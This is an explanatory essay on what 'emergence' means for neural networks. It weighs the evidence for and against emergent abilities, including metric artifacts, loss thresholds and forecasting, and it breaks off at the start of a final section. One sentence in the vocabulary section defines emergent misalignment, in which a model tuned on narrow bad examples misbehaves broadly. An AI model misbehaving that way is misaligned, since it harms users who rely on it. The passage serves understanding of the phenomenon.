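# The different meanings of "emergence" in deep learning, and how they get confused

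## What can "emergence" mean when it is said of a neural network?

Emergence is a term from philosophy and the natural sciences for properties that a whole has but its individual parts do not. A common example is the behaviour of an ant colony, which nobody could work out by watching a single ant. The English writer George Henry Lewes introduced the term in the 1870s, and the physicist Philip Anderson made the idea popular among scientists with his 1972 essay "More Is Different". Ten years later, the physicist John Hopfield applied it to networks of simple artificial neurons, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works with large neural networks, now use "emerge" to describe abilities, training curves, internal structures and sometimes minds. They have not agreed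 on a definition, and neither have researchers in other sciences, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026).

### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which start out random. Training means feeding the network examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the *loss*), and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. One round of adjustment is a *training step*. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some existing text. Programmers write the learning procedure, but as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its introduction to the subject, they do not write in facts such as that apples grow on trees, although a trained model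 does come to produce them.

*Scale* is the size of a model and its training, measured in parameters, data and computation. For example, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) took five sizes of small language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained nine new networks of each size to add to the one that already existed. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, with about two million tokens of text per step. Runs of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes a run's random choices, which here were the starting parameters and how the text was grouped into batches. Each run produced 154 *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the parameters: one before training, ten more up to step 512, and then one every thousand steps.

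While a network processes an input, its internal units take on values called *activations*. A *representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information, such as whether a word is a noun. The units in a language model are arranged in layers, and most layers contain *attention heads*. For each token, an attention head takes a weighted sum of information from other tokens, using weights that the network computes. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit has two attention heads, and the later one is called an *induction head*. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head attends to whatever followed "Mrs" the last time and copies it.

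Researchers have two main ways of looking inside a network. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable, such as part of speech, from the network's activations. An *intervention* changes an activation or an attention pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. In one common form, researchers run the network on one sentence, swap in an activation from another, and measure how much the prediction changes. A successful probe, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) puts it, reveals that information is present in the network, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the network uses it.

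### Five meanings

With that vocabulary, the meanings in circulation are quick to set out.

1. An *emergent ability* is an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and most writers add that it appears suddenly and unpredictably. Three-digit addition is the stock example: early language models were poor at it until they reached a certain size.
2. A *training transition* is an abrupt change in the behaviour or the internals of one network at some point in its training. Induction heads, for instance, form after roughly 2.5 billion tokens of text, which van der Wal and colleagues place near step 1,000 of their runs.
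3. An *untaught representation* is an internal variable that tracks something in the data or the task although no training label named it. Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello, turned out to carry the state of the board in its activations.
4. A property of the whole is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts but is unexpected (the philosopher David Chalmers's version) or if one can derive it only by simulation (Mark Bedau's). What a trained network will answer to a new question follows from its parameters and ordinary arithmetic, yet in practice the way to find out is to run it.
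5. A property of the whole is *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the facts about the parts. Chalmers thinks that consciousness has this relation to the physical facts about a brain.

In "emergent misalignment" and "emergent communication", the word "emergent" has a meaning similar to the one it has for an untaught representation, namely that nobody trained for the result. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples and it then misbehaves broadly. Emergent communication occurs when agents that train on a joint task develop their own signalling code.

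Others have counted the meanings differently. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find that the literature on language models uses the word for sudden jumps in accuracy with scale and for capacities nobody explicitly trained the model to have. Luccioni and Rogers (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, find at least four uses. They separate "absent in small models" from "sharp and unpredictable", and they also record the use of "emergent" for properties the model learned from its training data. That is more or less the opposite of "not trained for", yet both uses appear in the same field. Neither count includes training transitions, probably because both groups were examining claims about finished models.

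Weak and strong emergence differ from the other three meanings because they concern how the network is described and don't require any change in the network itself. A physicist can describe the same body of water as individual molecules, each with a position and a momentum, or as a fluid with a mass and a pressure. Krakauer and colleagues call the move from the longer description to the shorter one coarse-graining. They hold that any claim of emergence requires, at minimum, a new coarse-grained description that still predicts what the system does. This condition doesn't require abruptness, but it does require more than weak emergence does, since a property can easily be unexpected without any compact description that predicts it.

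### Three things a claim has to state

No one can check a claim like "in-context learning emerges in language models" until its author states what varies (model size, training step, or level of description), what they observe (a score, an internal structure, or a relation between parts and whole), and what contrast they are drawing. The five meanings of "emergence" differ on these three points.

| Meaning | What varies | What the researcher observes | The contrast |
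|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent ability | Scale, across separately trained models | A score on a task | Absent or present; usually also gradual or sudden |
| Training transition | Training step, within one network | A score, the loss, or an internal structure | Gradual or sudden |
| Untaught representation | Training step, but often only "before" and "after" | An internal structure | Taught or untaught |
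| Weak emergence | Level of description | A relation between parts and whole | Easily deducible, or deducible but unexpected or only by simulation |
| Strong emergence | Level of description | A relation between parts and whole | Deducible, or not deducible even in principle |

People who report untaught representations seldom talk about training steps, but they still need a comparison, and the natural one is the same network before it has learned anything. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, measure how efficiently their models represent grammar and meaning by comparing each probe with one trained on the random network at step 0. A representation counts as untaught whether it developed smoothly or all at once during training.

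In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Saying that it "emerges", without further detail, could mean several things. It could mean that large models have the ability and small ones do not. It could also mean that the ability arrives at a particular point in training, and van der Wal and colleagues link it to the stretch near step 1,000 in which induction heads form. A 2021 report quoted by Luccioni and Rogers called the few-shot performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emergent in the sense that nobody had specifically trained for it or anticipated it. A philosopher might call in-context learning weakly emergent, since it follows from how the parts combine but few people would have guessed it from the parameters.

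All four could be true together, or only some of them. Earlier work that van der Wal and colleagues cite found that induction heads and several other circuits appear in the Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, regardless of model size. These circuits are therefore new at a certain point in training, but within that range of sizes, they are not unique to the larger models.

Authors tend to be least careful about the contrast. Luccioni and Rogers point out that "untaught" alone can mean either that the model never saw training data for the property, or that it did and the developers were unaware of it. ChatGPT's plausible-looking (and often illegal) chess moves are untaught at most in the second sense, because there are so many chess games on the web. To establish the first sense, someone would have to show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's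 outputs. In 2023, Luccioni and Rogers knew of no study that had shown this for models trained on enormous bodies of text, nor of a method for doing so. It is much easier to show for a small network whose designers made all its training data themselves.

To draw a contrast, a definition of "emergent" must also exclude some properties. CSET notes that in the older, complex-systems sense, every ability and internal property of a trained network is emergent, since people design only the simple structure and the training algorithm. This seems right as a description of how deep learning differs from ordinary programming, but it doesn't distinguish one trained network from another, or addition from translation, so it can't support a claim that a particular ability is special. Defining "emergent" as "learned from the data" has the same problem, and Luccioni and Rogers suggest calling such properties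 simply "learned".

Some authors draw several contrasts at once. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper from which the scale-based definition comes, restates that definition in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He then gives reasons why such abilities are notable, among them that one cannot easily predict them by extrapolating from smaller models and that the trainer never explicitly specified them. These are separate facts, and each needs its own evidence. The trainer of a language model specifies only next-word prediction, so the lack of explicit specification holds equally for abilities that improve smoothly and for ones that small models already have.

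### Cho's definitions

Several people have tried to make the notion exact. The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho did it in a blog post, with three variables. Cho, in *Defining emergence*, writes $x$ for the quantity that the researcher varies, such as the number of parameters; $z$ for whatever the researcher does not control, such as the effects of the random seed; and $y$ for the quantity observed, such as accuracy. Averaging over $z$ gives $y = \mathbb{E}_z f(x,z)$, where $f$ stands for the whole business of training a network and measuring it. There is then "weak subjective emergence" if some point $x'$ exists such that

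$$\left|\mathbb{E}_z \tfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x',z)\right| > \left|\mathbb{E}_z \tfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}(\tilde{x},z)\right| + \delta \quad \text{for all } |\tilde{x}-x'|>\epsilon .$$

This means that the curve is steeper at one place than anywhere outside its immediate neighbourhood, by at least $\delta$. To test for this, Cho would train several networks at each size with different seeds, average their accuracies, find the two neighbouring sizes between which the average changes most, and check whether that change exceeds all the others by enough.

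The definition is subjective because the researcher picks $f$, $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, and the choice of axis alone can determine whether a curve counts as emergent. Suppose that accuracy rises linearly with the number of parameters. On an ordinary axis the slope is the same everywhere, so there is no emergence. On a logarithmic axis, which papers on scaling usually use for the number of parameters, the slope grows in proportion to the size of the model. The curve is nearly flat and then rises steeply at the right-hand end, which satisfies the definition if $\delta$ is small enough. Cho's "strong subjective emergence" addresses this kind of problem by requiring the steep part to survive a set of reasonable transformations of $x$ and $y$. If a jump over the number of training steps disappears when the same run is plotted against the overall magnitude of the parameters, the emergence was only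 weak. Cho also suggests taking the logarithm of $y$ repeatedly and counting how many rounds the jump survives.

The last kind is "objective emergence", in which the set-up leaves nothing to choose. Cho's example is an earlier experiment in which communicating agents settled on a symmetric pairwise protocol only if there were at least three of them. The number of agents is a simple count, and communication either succeeds or fails. Cho finds such cases less interesting because they are so constrained.

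Cho's "weak" and "strong" have nothing to do with the philosophers' terms. They grade how well a steep place in a curve holds up when the axes change, and deducibility does not come into it. The definitions fit emergent abilities and training transitions, since both come with a numerical axis, and even there the fit is loose. Nothing in them requires the ability to be absent at first, so a jump from 60% to 70% would count. A curve with two equally steep jumps, well apart, would not count at all. And averaging over seeds can erase exactly what one was looking for: if every run jumps, but each at a different point, the average climbs gently. (Cho does wonder in passing whether the average is the right thing to take.)

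### Emergence for a sequence of models

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, comes at the problem from the side of the measurement. The starting point is a sequence of models $M_s$, where $s$ may be scale, training time, the diversity of the data or some other parameter. For a task condition $\lambda$, the "ability observable" $A_s(\lambda)$ is the average score, between 0 and 1, that the model $M_s$ earns on the questions that come up under that condition. As a sum over questions $q$, this is

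$$A_s(\lambda) = \sum_q p_\lambda(q)\, m(M_s,q),$$

where $p_\lambda(q)$ is the probability of drawing question $q$, together with its reference answer, and $m$ is the metric, the rule that turns the model's output into a score. Zhao insists that the sequence, the distribution of questions and the metric all belong to the definition. Someone who swaps the metric has not taken a second look at the same emergence. They have defined another observable.

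An observable is then an "emergence candidate" if every finite model gives a smooth curve in $\lambda$, but the curves approach a limit that changes sharply near some critical value $\lambda_c$. For example, let $\lambda$ be the amount of helpful context that comes with each question, and let the model's score be $A_s(\lambda) = 1/(1+e^{-s(\lambda-\lambda_c)})$, where a larger $s$ means a larger model. For $s=10$, going from 0.1 below the critical value to 0.1 above it raises the score from 27% to 73%. For $s=100$, the same change raises it from almost 0% to almost 100%. The curve is continuous for every finite $s$, but as $s$ grows it approaches a step from 0 to 1 at $\lambda_c$.

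That sudden change happens as $\lambda$ varies, but claims about emergent abilities usually concern a sudden change as model size $s$ grows. If we hold the context in the toy formula at 0.1 above the critical value, the score rises gradually with size, from 73% at $s=10$ to 88% at $s=20$ and 99% at $s=50$. So a family of models can satisfy Zhao's definition without showing any sudden jump with size.

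Zhao regards a candidate as only a hypothesis, and reserves the term "mechanistic emergence" for cases in which the score depends on an internal mechanism whose limiting form is "qualitatively different" from what small models have. The evidence should include interventions, such as removing the mechanism to see whether the ability disappears too. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues had already proposed something similar in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024). They count a capability as emergent if performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve this way at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the model learning some structure that underlies the data, such as the grammar of a language. On their account, the structure emerges, and the change in capabilities is only what one observes. They deliberately exclude the "without supervision" use of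 the word.

Defining emergence by structure instead of score removes some of the arbitrariness in Cho's version, because whether a circuit exists does not depend on how an axis is labeled. But it introduces another kind of arbitrariness, since Zhao does not specify when two mechanisms differ qualitatively, and Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave "structure" informal. Anyone who claims emergence under either definition still has to name the structure and explain how they would have detected its absence.

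## Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models, or does the scoring make it look so?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) supported the scale-based definition with a survey of published results in which scores rose suddenly with scale. A year later, critics argued that the suddenness came from how researchers had scored the models.

### The curves of 2022

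Each point on Wei and colleagues' curves represents a separate, finished model. The horizontal axis shows the computation used to train it, in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), on a logarithmic scale. The vertical axis shows its score on a task. In most cases, the prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues counted a task as emergent if models scored at the level of random guessing up to some size and well above it beyond that size. They call this change a phase transition, a term from physics.

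On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs and 13 billion parameters. The scores of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose similarly at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

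Models needed the most scale to pass Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed it. Its developers suspected the network's design or training objective and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM kept the basic design and passed at 540 billion parameters and $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, so more scale was enough.

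Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks by hand from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of tests. They listed 58 as improving smoothly and 25 as emergent, or improving suddenly, with GPT-3 or LaMDA. More tasks improved suddenly only with PaLM, and on dozens of others no model beat guessing. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. For example, they listed "simple arithmetic" as smooth and "modified arithmetic" as emergent.

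The curves have few points in the size range where the jumps appear. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, a DeepMind family, goes straight from 7 billion to 280 billion. A "jump" on MMLU between those two Gopher models is a line joining two points, one for a model forty times larger than the other. Wei later granted that testing enough intermediate sizes might give a continuous curve. He thought this would still be emergence, because the curve would be flat below some size and rise above it, and one still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part.

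The size at which an ability appears varies between model families, as Wei and colleagues noted. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because of better training data. By 2023, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model was outscoring the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang's 2025 analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, found that increasing size beyond about 7 billion parameters brought no reliable gains on six of the easier benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In the 2022 survey, models of that size scored no better than chance on MMLU. The finding that three-digit addition emerges at 13 billion parameters therefore applies to GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it, not necessarily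 to other models.

### How a smooth improvement becomes a sudden score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a more serious challenge than a moving threshold by questioning whether the models had changed abruptly at all. They addressed sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs as scale increases, which is more specific than "absent in small models, present in large ones".

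They begin with the loss per token on the task. Suppose that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0 .$$

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Reversing this gives the probability $p$ of getting one token right:

$$p(N) = e^{-L(N)} .$$

As $N$ grows, $L$ sinks towards 0 and $p$ climbs towards 1, with no break anywhere. Now suppose that the answer is $K$ tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

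$$\text{exact match} \approx p^K = e^{-K L(N)} .$$

A researcher could instead use edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct answer. If we count only replacements, its expected value is the expected number of wrong tokens, $K(1-p)$, which is linear in $p$.

For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics come out as follows.

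| Probability of getting a token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that a 100-question test records zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | about 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.3 | about 0 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. If errors are independent, the first improvement raises the exact-match score by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 32. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think that the model had barely improved at first and then improved suddenly.

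The last column shows why small models seem to lack the ability altogether. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 will most likely get no answers right on a test of 100 questions, which is the same score as a model with no chance of answering correctly. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer.

Under the formula, a longer answer shifts the whole exact-match curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis, without making it steeper. With $\alpha=-0.5$, for example, a model has to be 100 times larger to reach the same score on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. For long answers, all but the largest available models may therefore lie on the flat left end of the curve.

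The derivation assumes that errors on different digits are independent and that the loss *on this task* falls smoothly as models grow. The first assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that mishandles carrying tends to get several digits wrong together. When errors cluster like this, exact match is higher than $p^K$ for the same $p$, so the formula exaggerates the flatness of the curve. The second assumption matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues support it with scaling laws, the finding that a model's average loss on test data falls smoothly with size. But that average covers every kind of text, and the digits of sums make up very little of it, so a sharp drop in the loss on those digits would hardly show.

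### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family because anyone could query those models. They had the four sizes that OpenAI then offered (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores showed the familiar sudden rise when the answer was four or five digits long, but the same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by edit distance. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model answered above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^K$ implies.

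Berti and colleagues dispute what the plots show. They see irregularities in several edit-distance curves, and they object that the plot with the extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues say the data "qualitatively" match their mathematical model but give no error bounds or statistical test. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724, its answer is one token away from the correct 9724 but off by 7,000.

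The complaint about statistics is fair, and four model sizes are very few for judging smoothness, especially with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. The complaint about the axis is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that exact match rises a great deal, since their own formula predicts it. They argue that the rise is about as large as steady progress on single digits would produce. Even if edit distance is a poor test of arithmetic, it can still show roughly how close a model is to passing a better test.

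Wei makes a related objection, that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. For many tasks people care about exact match, so a sudden rise in it is a real change for whoever relies on the model. This seems right, and it is compatible with everything that Schaeffer and colleagues measured. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone tracking a model's steady improvement could have predicted when exact match would rise.

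### Which metrics the jumps come from

Most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to use published scores for these. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly at a certain size, the jump should show up under any sensible metric, whereas if the metric creates the jump, jumps should cluster in a few metrics. They searched BIG-Bench for jumps using an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's scores by a typical difference between one model size and the next. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics had any case that looked emergent. A separate list of emergent abilities, which Wei had marked by hand, included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

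The 92% is less impressive if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics anyway, because most cases of anything would then fall under them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and the other metrics show no jump. Berti and colleagues object to the cut-off for the emergence score, which they say is 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

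Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about chance. With some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are so many curves to look at that a few will have a sharp kink through noise alone. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is closer to 90,000. The warning stands either way.)

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately used metrics to create sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear all at once. Giving credit only when every character in a sequence was right produced a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters. These experiments show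 that the choice of metric is enough to produce a sudden jump, but they don't prove that the published curves for language models arose this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions. In a preprint of May 2023, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published later that year, they wrote "possibly responsible for some" and allowed that others might be genuinely abrupt.

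### Multiple choice and the problem of the baseline

The formula $p^K$ explains exact match on long answers, but it doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model picks one option and the answer is effectively one token long. Yet according to the preprint, emergent abilities appear most often on multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, calling a lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because jumps also occur on many classification tasks.

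For multiple-choice tasks, the explanation has to come from a different feature of the metric. The grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so that option's probability can rise considerably without changing the grade. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. On the tasks they chose, the sudden improvement disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, because the fourth, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either.

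Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a falling Brier score does not necessarily mean that a model is getting better at the task. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so the improvement comes entirely from spreading the probability evenly, and only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge of the answers. Assuming that LaMDA's published Brier scores were averages over the options, Du and colleagues calculated the guessing baseline for each of the four tasks and concluded that only the largest model beat it.

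Wei and colleagues report similar evidence in their own appendix, where they measured cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, on six BIG-Bench tasks for which LaMDA seemed to have emergent abilities. On all six, the loss fell as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, while the official scores stayed near the floor. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong options fell too, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities to all the options. The probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at a certain size, and accuracy rose around that size.

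So the case against sudden abilities is weakest for the kind of test that supplies most of the examples. A continuous metric may measure smooth progress in something other than answering the questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the exchange, emphasizing the need to read any metric, continuous or not, against the right baseline for the task.

### Jumps under partial credit

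For tasks in which the model writes out an answer, Wei and colleagues tried another way to rule out the metric as the cause of the jump. They plotted results on three emergent BIG-Bench tasks under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly correct text, and the jump appeared under all of them.

In the final version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit doesn't make a metric linear. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the output with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates, so the score is zero if no four-word run matches. Even a perfect three-word answer gets zero, because it contains no four-word run. In simulations, ROUGE also fell steeply when the per-token error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.1. The BLEU and ROUGE curves are therefore much weaker evidence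 that abilities appear suddenly. Their appendix doesn't discuss BLEURT.

Wei's best counterexample uses cross-entropy loss instead of these metrics, so it involves no raising to the power of $K$ and no cut-off. On the task of transliterating text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, LaMDA's loss has a large kink at about the model size where the score starts to rise sharply. If the loss bends there, the derivation's premise of a smooth loss on the task fails in this case. The original survey reports such an "elbow" in the loss for all three of the written-answer tasks it examined, although Wei describes the curve for modified arithmetic as somewhat smoother than its exact-match score.

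Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Exact match can't produce this shape from a steadily rising $p$, because $p^K$ rises whenever $p$ does. The models' token-by-token performance must therefore have changed direction too. The change need not have been sudden, but extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted further decline instead of improvement.

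### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues proposed plotting performance against *pre-training loss* instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the average loss on the general text the model learns from. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they have learned, depending on how much text they saw. To compare models fairly, Du and colleagues trained all of theirs with the same architecture on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three large models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets.

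Checkpoints with the same pre-training loss scored about the same, whatever the model's size. On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

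Their definition connects to the older one through the scaling law for the loss. Let $\eta$ be the loss at which the ability begins, and suppose that the number of training tokens is fixed, so that the loss depends on size alone:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of size can remove, and $N_0$ and $a$ are positive constants. Setting $L(N)$ equal to $\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the size at which performance leaves the floor:

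$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/a} .$$

A threshold in loss produces a threshold in size for any family of models trained on the same amount of text. It also explains why the size threshold moves when developers train small models for longer.

To test whether the metric caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The bend at a pretraining loss near 2.2 remained under both, once they compared the Brier score with its baseline of 0.75. This is the best evidence that some thresholds aren't caused by a discontinuous metric, though it covers only the two exam datasets. The mathematics problems were still scored by exact match, so $p^K$ could explain their flat stretch.

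Du and colleagues' finding is also milder than the word "emergence" suggests. The curve bends at a loss of 2.2, but scores then climb gradually as the loss falls further. The bend is visible mainly in successive checkpoints of three training runs. Of the 28 smaller models they trained separately, on up to 500 billion tokens, practically none scored above baseline on the four harder datasets. The result is therefore at least as much about the course of training as about the size of the finished model.

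The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other models either, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Even models with properly matched losses may differ in what they can do. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others (2025) in which two models with equal perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, performed very differently on downstream tasks after a shift in the training data.

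### Explaining a jump is easier than forecasting one

Wei accepts that some jumps have a smooth counterpart under another metric. He would be impressed by a smooth metric that let people predict the jump from small models, but when he wrote his reply in 2023 he knew of no substantial evidence that any did. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but other behaviours, he writes, were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. Finding a smooth curve after the large model exists is much easier than predicting the jump, because one can try metrics until one works.

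The arithmetic example gives some idea of what a forecast might have looked like. Ganguli and others (2022), whose figures Berti and colleagues quote, measured three-digit addition at 1% accuracy for a model of 6 billion parameters, 8% for one of 13 billion and 80% for one of 175 billion. By the formula above, exact match is $e^{-KL}$, so the loss on the whole answer is the negative logarithm of the accuracy, which is 4.6 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the middle one. Extending a power law through these two values to 175 billion parameters gives a loss of about 0.34, and so an accuracy of about 72%, compared with the measured 80%. Rounding in the 1% figure alone could move the forecast anywhere between 63% and 81%.

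In this famous case, a large part of the surprise comes from plotting accuracy directly. But the calculation is easy to make now that the answer is known, and a two-parameter curve will fit two points perfectly even if it is the wrong curve. The calculation also needed a model that already scored 8%. With only the smaller GPT-3 models and an ordinary test set, the accuracies would have rounded to zero, leaving no trend to extend.

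Forecasting has since improved, at least on average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on downstream tasks often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions, as Krajewski and others found in 2025, but that such laws frequently fail in realistic conditions, where metrics are noisy and models come from different developers. One response, close to what Wei had asked for, is to predict pre-training loss from computation and then predict the score from the loss.

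*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy, instead of using a fixed formula. The network predicts later accuracy from the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, without knowing the outcome. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for scaling laws that assume an S-shaped curve, and it also worked for model families it had not seen. But this average is weak evidence of how well the method predicts emergent abilities. If 60 of the tasks change slowly and six jump, a method can miss all six jumps by a fair margin and still have a small average error. The paper also reports that accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls with scale, which a forecast based only on a falling average loss would miss.

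### Newer tests

Researchers have since looked for jumps in many more models and in cleaner experiments, with differing results. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analyzed Open LLM Leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic pattern of flat scores followed by a sharp rise. The fitted curves were continuous and often wavy. On the harder benchmarks, gains became unreliable beyond about 84 billion parameters, and some scores declined.

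That is a much broader base than the handful of flagship models in the 2022 survey, and it is evidence against sudden jumps being a general law of scale. It is weaker evidence against jumps within a single model family, because the leaderboard mixes models that different developers trained on different data for different lengths of time. If each family improved suddenly at a different size, the average across all of them would still rise gradually.

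A controlled experiment by Gu and others (2025), as Berti and colleagues describe it, found sudden transitions even in validation loss, a continuous metric that needs neither an exact match nor a choice among options. The researchers trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies, then tested whether the models had learned the facts in them. Below a critical model size, or below a critical share of biographies in the mixture, the models learned almost none of the facts, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times. Because the researchers created the biographies, they knew exactly what the models could have learned and from where.

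This result makes it hard to argue that every sharp change with scale is an artifact of scoring, but it doesn't show how many of the abilities in the 2022 survey are like the biographies and how many are like long addition. Some of the published jumps may also be partly due to the random seed, since most curves have only one training run per size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, then reports that the suddenness is contested. On the evidence so far, suddenness has to be checked task by task, and a jump in exact-match scores on long answers should be presumed to come from the scoring until shown otherwise.

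### Outputs and what produces them

All these tests examine models' outputs. In their arithmetic test, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the outputs fixed and changed how they were scored. This isolates the effect of the scoring, but it can't show how a model arrives at an answer.

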